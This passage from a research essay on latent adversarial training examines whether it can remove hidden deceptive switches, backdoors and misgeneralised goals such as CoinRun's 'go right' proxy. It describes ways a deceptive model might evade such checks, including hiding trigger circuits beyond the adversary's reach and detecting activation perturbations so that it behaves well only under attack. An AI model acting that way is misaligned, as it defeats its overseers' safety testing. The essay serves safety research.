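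The argument needs a state that is inactive during ordinary training and leads to visibly bad behaviour when activated. The first premise is trivially true in the sense that everything a network does passes through its activations, but this doesn't guarantee that such a state exists. A deceptive model might have one. Jermyn suspected that early deception would consist of a small circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. A model with a plain proxy goal, such as seeking its raters' approval, needs no switch. It runs the same computation in training and in deployment, and that computation gives the right answers in training, so the adversary has no dormant state to activate.

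### Whether the adversary can reach the state

Several readers of Jermyn's post doubted that the Surgeon could flip the switch even when there was one. One reader imagined an Agent in which a single activation becomes very large when the input contains the factors of RSA-2048. A Surgeon that can change each activation only slightly would have to find small changes to the many activations that feed this switch. Finding them could be as hard as factoring the number if only the factors have the right effect.

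Jermyn replied that the cap on changes could depend on the Agent's weights. Each layer can enlarge its input by at most a certain factor, and the product of these factors limits how large any activation can get. (Jermyn used eigenvalues, but the correct factor for a general weight matrix is its largest singular value.) A Surgeon with this cap could set the switch as high as any real input could. But the product grows quickly. Sixteen layers with a factor of 1.5 each give a limit of about 657 times the size of the input, and a perturbation that large would overwhelm almost any model.

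As a compromise, Jermyn suggested starting with tight limits and loosening them as the Agent becomes more robust. A reader proposed training the Surgeon in step with the Agent or giving it more computation, and Jermyn liked the idea. Jermyn thought developers could always make the Surgeon strong enough, but it was an open question whether a model that does what people want could still withstand it.

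Gradient search also works only if harmful behaviour appears gradually. If a slightly deceptive state is slightly harmful, the gradient points towards more deceptive states, but if harm begins abruptly, there is no gradient to follow. A reader worried that harm might begin abruptly in more capable models. Jermyn accepted that the method assumes a gradual onset, and thought that a model assembled from pre-trained parts could become suddenly deceptive more easily than one trained as a whole.

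Another objection is that training might make the Agent's internal workings harder to attack without making them safer. The reader who raised it called such a model "encrypted", which might mean no more than that its dangerous circuits lie just beyond what the Surgeon can find. Another reader replied that a model could do this deliberately only if it knew and could control its own activations, which would be very difficult.

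The change doesn't have to be deliberate, however, because gradient descent makes whatever change lowers the loss. In the earlier hidden-switch example, a switch with a value of 144 instead of 6, and an outgoing weight of 1/6, would resist a perturbation of 6 exactly as well as the repaired model does, yet the trigger would still work every time. Training is unlikely to produce this change, because a switch that stays at zero on ordinary inputs gives no gradient for enlarging it. But training could enlarge features that are active during it. Jermyn conceded that the method encourages such enlargement, and hoped that the Agent would instead learn to recognise a "rogue thought" as something not to act on.

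For a similar reason, Jermyn doubts that LAT would work on models that are already robustly deceptive. Such a model may have no simple internal switch for the adversary to find, so training would have to begin before deception developed. The published LAT experiments on chat models start with finished models. Sheshadri and colleagues' success with backdoors shows that training a finished model can suppress a planted behaviour, but those models had not been trained to hide the behaviour from an adversary.

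Even if the adversary reaches the right state, training may suppress the harmful act without removing its link to that state. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and leave studying the mechanisms to future work. Later results are discouraging. Fine-tuning restored harmful answers in a LAT model about as easily as in an undefended one, and after LAT, refusal still depended on a direction that is easy to remove.

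### States that no input can produce

*Enhancing safety alignment in LLMs via realistic latent adversarial training*, an undated proposal for a master's project at the University of Oxford, argues that current methods let the adversary create states that no prompt can produce, which wastes part of the model's capacity. Developers reduce this waste by keeping perturbations close to the hidden states of known harmful prompts, but this also excludes states that a new kind of jailbreak might cause. The proposal, which reports no results, would restrict the adversary to states that prompts can produce, letting it search more widely.

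Casper and colleagues deliberately let the adversary create states that no real input can produce, and suggest that this could help LAT support stronger assurances in high-stakes uses. If a model behaves well in every state within a certain distance of a known one, it also behaves well on any real input that leads to a state in that region. Including unreachable states may make the model less capable, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee. LAT doesn't provide such a guarantee, because gradient search tests only a few of the states in the region and a new jailbreak may lead to a state outside it.

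Restricting the adversary to reachable states could also exclude the state that matters most. In the RSA-2048 example, a real input could produce the dangerous state, but nobody knows how to write that input. A method that checks whether a state is reachable by searching for a prompt that produces it would reject this state, and a method that learns from ordinary text what realistic states look like probably would too.

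### The coin at the end of the level

Even if the adversary could reach every relevant state and training removed every harmful link, the model could still have the wrong goal if the training examples never distinguished that goal from the right one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

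The agent's score can hide its failure to learn the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with random coin positions, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin and often ran straight past it. Its small advantage may come only from avoiding hazards and not getting stuck.

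A small calculation shows what LAT might do in this situation. Suppose the agent's hidden state contains two features. A "go right" feature has the value 4 when the end of the level is to the right. A "coin" feature has the value 1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left. The agent multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a logit, which determines the probability of moving right. In training, right is always the correct move.

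An agent that gives "go right" a weight of 0.5 and ignores the coin has a logit of $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. An agent that gives "coin" a weight of 2 and ignores "go right" has the same logit, $2 \times 1 = 2$. Both have a loss of $\ln(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.127$, so the ordinary training loss does not favor either agent.

A latent adversary with an L2 bound of $\epsilon$ does most damage by pushing directly against the weights, which lowers the logit by $\epsilon$ times the length of the weight vector:

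$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attacked}} = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-(w^\top h \,-\, \epsilon \|w\|_2)}\big)$$

Here $h$ holds the two features and $w$ holds their weights. The table uses a bound of 0.5. Its last row shows the weights that give the lowest loss under attack while keeping the ordinary logit at 2.

| Agent | Weight on "go right" | Weight on "coin" | Ordinary loss | Loss under attack | Chance of moving right when the coin is on the left |
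|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only "go right" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.160 | 0.88 |
| Uses only "coin" | 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.12 |
| Best mixture | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.127 | 0.159 | 0.85 |

LAT favours "go right" because the network represents it more strongly than the coin. A large feature needs only a small weight, which limits the damage the adversary can do. If the coin feature had size 4 and "go right" had size 1, the preference would reverse, and the best mixture would move right only 15 per cent of the time when the coin was on the left. The labels are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to identify the coin as the intended goal.

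This preference would disappear if each perturbation were limited relative to the size of the feature it changes, much like the normalised distance that Casper and colleagues tried. But the agent would then minimise its loss by relying equally on both features, so it would be as likely to go left as right when they disagreed. Real networks are more complicated because training can also change the size of the features. With a fixed bound, LAT might simply enlarge whichever feature the agent already uses.

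In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found a similar effect when the adversary perturbs inputs. They studied linear models with *core* features, which determine the answer, and *spurious* features, which are only correlated with it. Under an L2 bound, adversarial training made the models rely more on spurious features, because an adversary can concentrate its whole perturbation budget on the core features if the model uses only those, but must spread it if the model uses both kinds. When the bound limited only the largest change to any one feature, adversarial training increased this reliance only if the spurious features were larger in scale than the core ones.

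Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained classifiers did. This work did not perturb hidden layers, but LAT on language models usually also has an L2 bound, so it may similarly increase reliance on spurious features.

Changing the training levels works much better. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin in a random position in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. These levels provide the missing information because running to the end no longer always means collecting the coin.

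This remedy requires somebody to think of the proxy and vary the right thing, and a little variation is not always enough. In one of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments, the agent's reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in a fairly large region.

### When the original answer is no longer right

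Increasing the perturbation bound to 2 lets the adversary change the coin feature from 1 to −1, the value it would have if the coin were on the left. The label is still "right" because the actual coin hasn't moved. The agent that follows the coin now has a logit of −2 and a loss of 2.13, while the agent that follows "go right" has a loss of 0.31. Training therefore penalises the agent with the intended goal for responding sensibly to its own hidden state. With enough of this training, that agent could learn to ignore the coin.

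Although the label is correct, since the coin is on the right, a real level with the coin on the left may produce the same hidden state. The later layers would then receive the same input in both cases, so an agent trained to go right in that state would go right in both.

Image classifiers show a similar trade-off. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) found that training classifiers to withstand small pixel changes made them more likely to keep their original answer when a change altered what the picture showed. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) found such changes even within the range where a classifier was provably robust. The proof guaranteed that the classifier's answer would stay the same, but human labellers gave the altered images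 a different label.

Something similar may happen in refusal training. When the adversary removes the signal that a request is harmful, the resulting state may resemble that of an innocent request, and the defence step trains the model to refuse anyway. This may partly explain why a LAT version of Llama-3 refused nearly every prompt in a difficult set of harmless ones. The benign loss counteracts this, but it may not help with kinds of harmless request that are missing from the training data.

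The problem does not arise when the right behavior is the same in every situation. A coding assistant should not sabotage its users' software, whether its hidden state indicates a test or real use. Casper and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind, training a model never to output certain harmful strings, even under a latent adversary with very few restrictions. LAT is better suited to enforcing such prohibitions than to teaching goals, because most goals require different actions in different circumstances. When a perturbation changes how the model represents its circumstances, the right action may change too.

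### Whether models can detect the perturbation

LAT also relies on the model responding to an altered state as it would to a real one. If the model can detect alterations to its activations, training could lower the loss by making it behave well whenever it detects one, without changing its response to a real trigger. In the Sleeper Agents study, adversarial training on prompts sometimes had a comparable effect.

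*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can detect such changes. Lindsey told each model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added a vector representing a concept such as "dust" or "poetry", and asked whether the model detected anything. At the layer and injection strength that worked best, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models released as products reported one.

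Detection depended heavily on the kind of vector and on the question asked. Random vectors had to be larger before Opus 4.1 reported them, and even then it reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. LAT finds its perturbations by gradient search, so they are neither concept vectors nor random ones, and Lindsey's results don't show how easily a model could detect them.

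Studies disagree on whether open models can detect changes to their own computation. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight models whether something had changed their computation, and none answered better than chance. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked three models which of ten tokens had received an injected concept. The models chose correctly 44 to 66 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, but accuracy fell below chance when the injected vectors were random ones of the same size. Zou and colleagues used the concepts, layers and strengths that had worked best in earlier trials, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

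For LAT, the contents of a model's activations matter more than its reports, because training can use information that the model doesn't report. In two of the models that Ferrara studied, a simple linear classifier detected interventions from the activations with 75 and 95.8 per cent accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report interventions identified all 100 test cases and raised no false alarms in 100 unaltered runs.

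Other studies also suggest that the information is present and that fairly small changes bring it out. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, removed the injection, and then asked the model about it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested the effect of removing the refusal direction. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to report injections and tested them on new concepts.

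| Study | Model | Detection before (%) | Change | Detection after (%) | False alarms after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3 | Adding a document on how introspection might work | 39.9 | 0.8 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma-3-27B | 10.8 | Removing the refusal direction | 63.8 | 7.3 |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | Fine-tuning to report injections | 95.5 | 0.0 |

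The figures in the first row are the average probability of answering "yes". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found a clear signal in the model's later layers that mostly faded in the last two or three layers, before the model answered. The same document made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, so prompting does not reliably bring out the ability.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it, and tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Zou and colleagues describe two other criticisms, that the models may only be detecting anomalies in general and that an injection may make them more likely to say "yes" to any question. In LAT, detecting a general anomaly would be enough for a model to behave differently under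 attack.

The type of training may also matter. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* finds that training on pairs of better and worse answers, as in DPO, produces the ability to detect perturbations, while fine-tuning on good answers alone does not. Sheshadri and colleagues used DPO to repair backdoored models, but no published test appears to show whether this made the models better at detecting perturbations.

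Detecting a perturbation does not necessarily help a model resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that models they had trained to detect perturbations were easier to steer than the originals. Steering made Gemma-2-9B give a chosen wrong answer 39.6 per cent of the time after the training, up from 14.1 per cent before. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics. In 3.8 per cent of its answers, the model stopped, started again and did better. Much of this recovery was a reaction to the off-topic text it had already written.

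Neither study trained a model to resist the perturbations it detected, but LAT directly rewards good behaviour under attack, so it could teach a model to use detection for resistance. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models detected only vectors that pointed in similar directions to those in their training data. A detector that formed during LAT might likewise respond to perturbations from gradient search but miss the shift that a real trigger causes. The model would then withstand latent attacks like those used in training and still fail when the trigger appeared.

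### How to test the question directly

No published experiment appears to test whether LAT reduces goal misgeneralisation. Even the target-free method that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026 is about refusing harmful requests, not which goal a model has learned.

The closest experiment is in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which reduced goal misgeneralization with an adversary that chooses training environments instead of perturbing activations. The adversary looks for levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's own. If the coin is worth 10 points and the agent runs past it, the regret is 10. If the coin is unreachable, the regret is 0, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing impossible levels. This adversary avoids the labelling problem because the reward moves with the coin. But it needs a way to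 generate levels in which pursuing the proxy doesn't achieve the intended goal.

CoinRun would be a good first test for LAT. Researchers could train several agents with the coin always at the right-hand end, then continue training copies of each agent in five ways:

- with no perturbation
- with random perturbations of the hidden state
- with attacks on the image
- with latent attacks at several layers and bounds
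- with the coin placed at random in 2 per cent of levels, to show how much improvement is possible

The latent attacks would have to happen during play, and the agent would have to be trained on the reward it earns while perturbed. Training it to match its own unperturbed moves would only preserve the goal it already had. The researchers should also choose the layers and perturbation bounds without looking at results on the test levels.

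The test levels should put the coin off the route to the end, because otherwise an agent that ignores the coin can still collect it more than half the time. The test should also use several thousand levels. With 1,000, each agent's score would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a difference like the one between 59.13 and 55.50 per cent could be due to chance.

Success in this one game would not show that LAT can identify the intended goal in other games. A second game could have the same training levels and rewards, but designers who want the agent to reach the end and don't care about the coin. A training method that uses only those levels would produce the same agent for both games. When the coin and the end of the level lie in different directions, that agent can satisfy only one set of designers. LAT therefore can't identify the intended goal in general, though it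 might be biased towards the kinds of goal that people usually intend.

To look for such a bias, the researchers could repeat the test in games with other ambiguities. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The researchers could also vary how strongly the network represents the intended goal, for instance by making the coin larger or brighter. If LAT helped only when the coin was conspicuous, that would support the calculation above. If it helped in most games whatever the coin looked like, the calculation would be missing something important.

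A separate experiment should test an agent whose behaviour changes in response to a hidden trigger, the case Jermyn designed the method for. Researchers could train an agent to collect the coin unless a rare symbol appears in the level, apply LAT without showing the symbol, and then test the agent on levels that contain it. They could also train a linear classifier to distinguish perturbed states from ordinary ones, remove the direction it relies on, and attack the agent again. If removing this direction made the agent behave badly under attack, but removing a random one did not, the agent had probably learned to recognise the attack.
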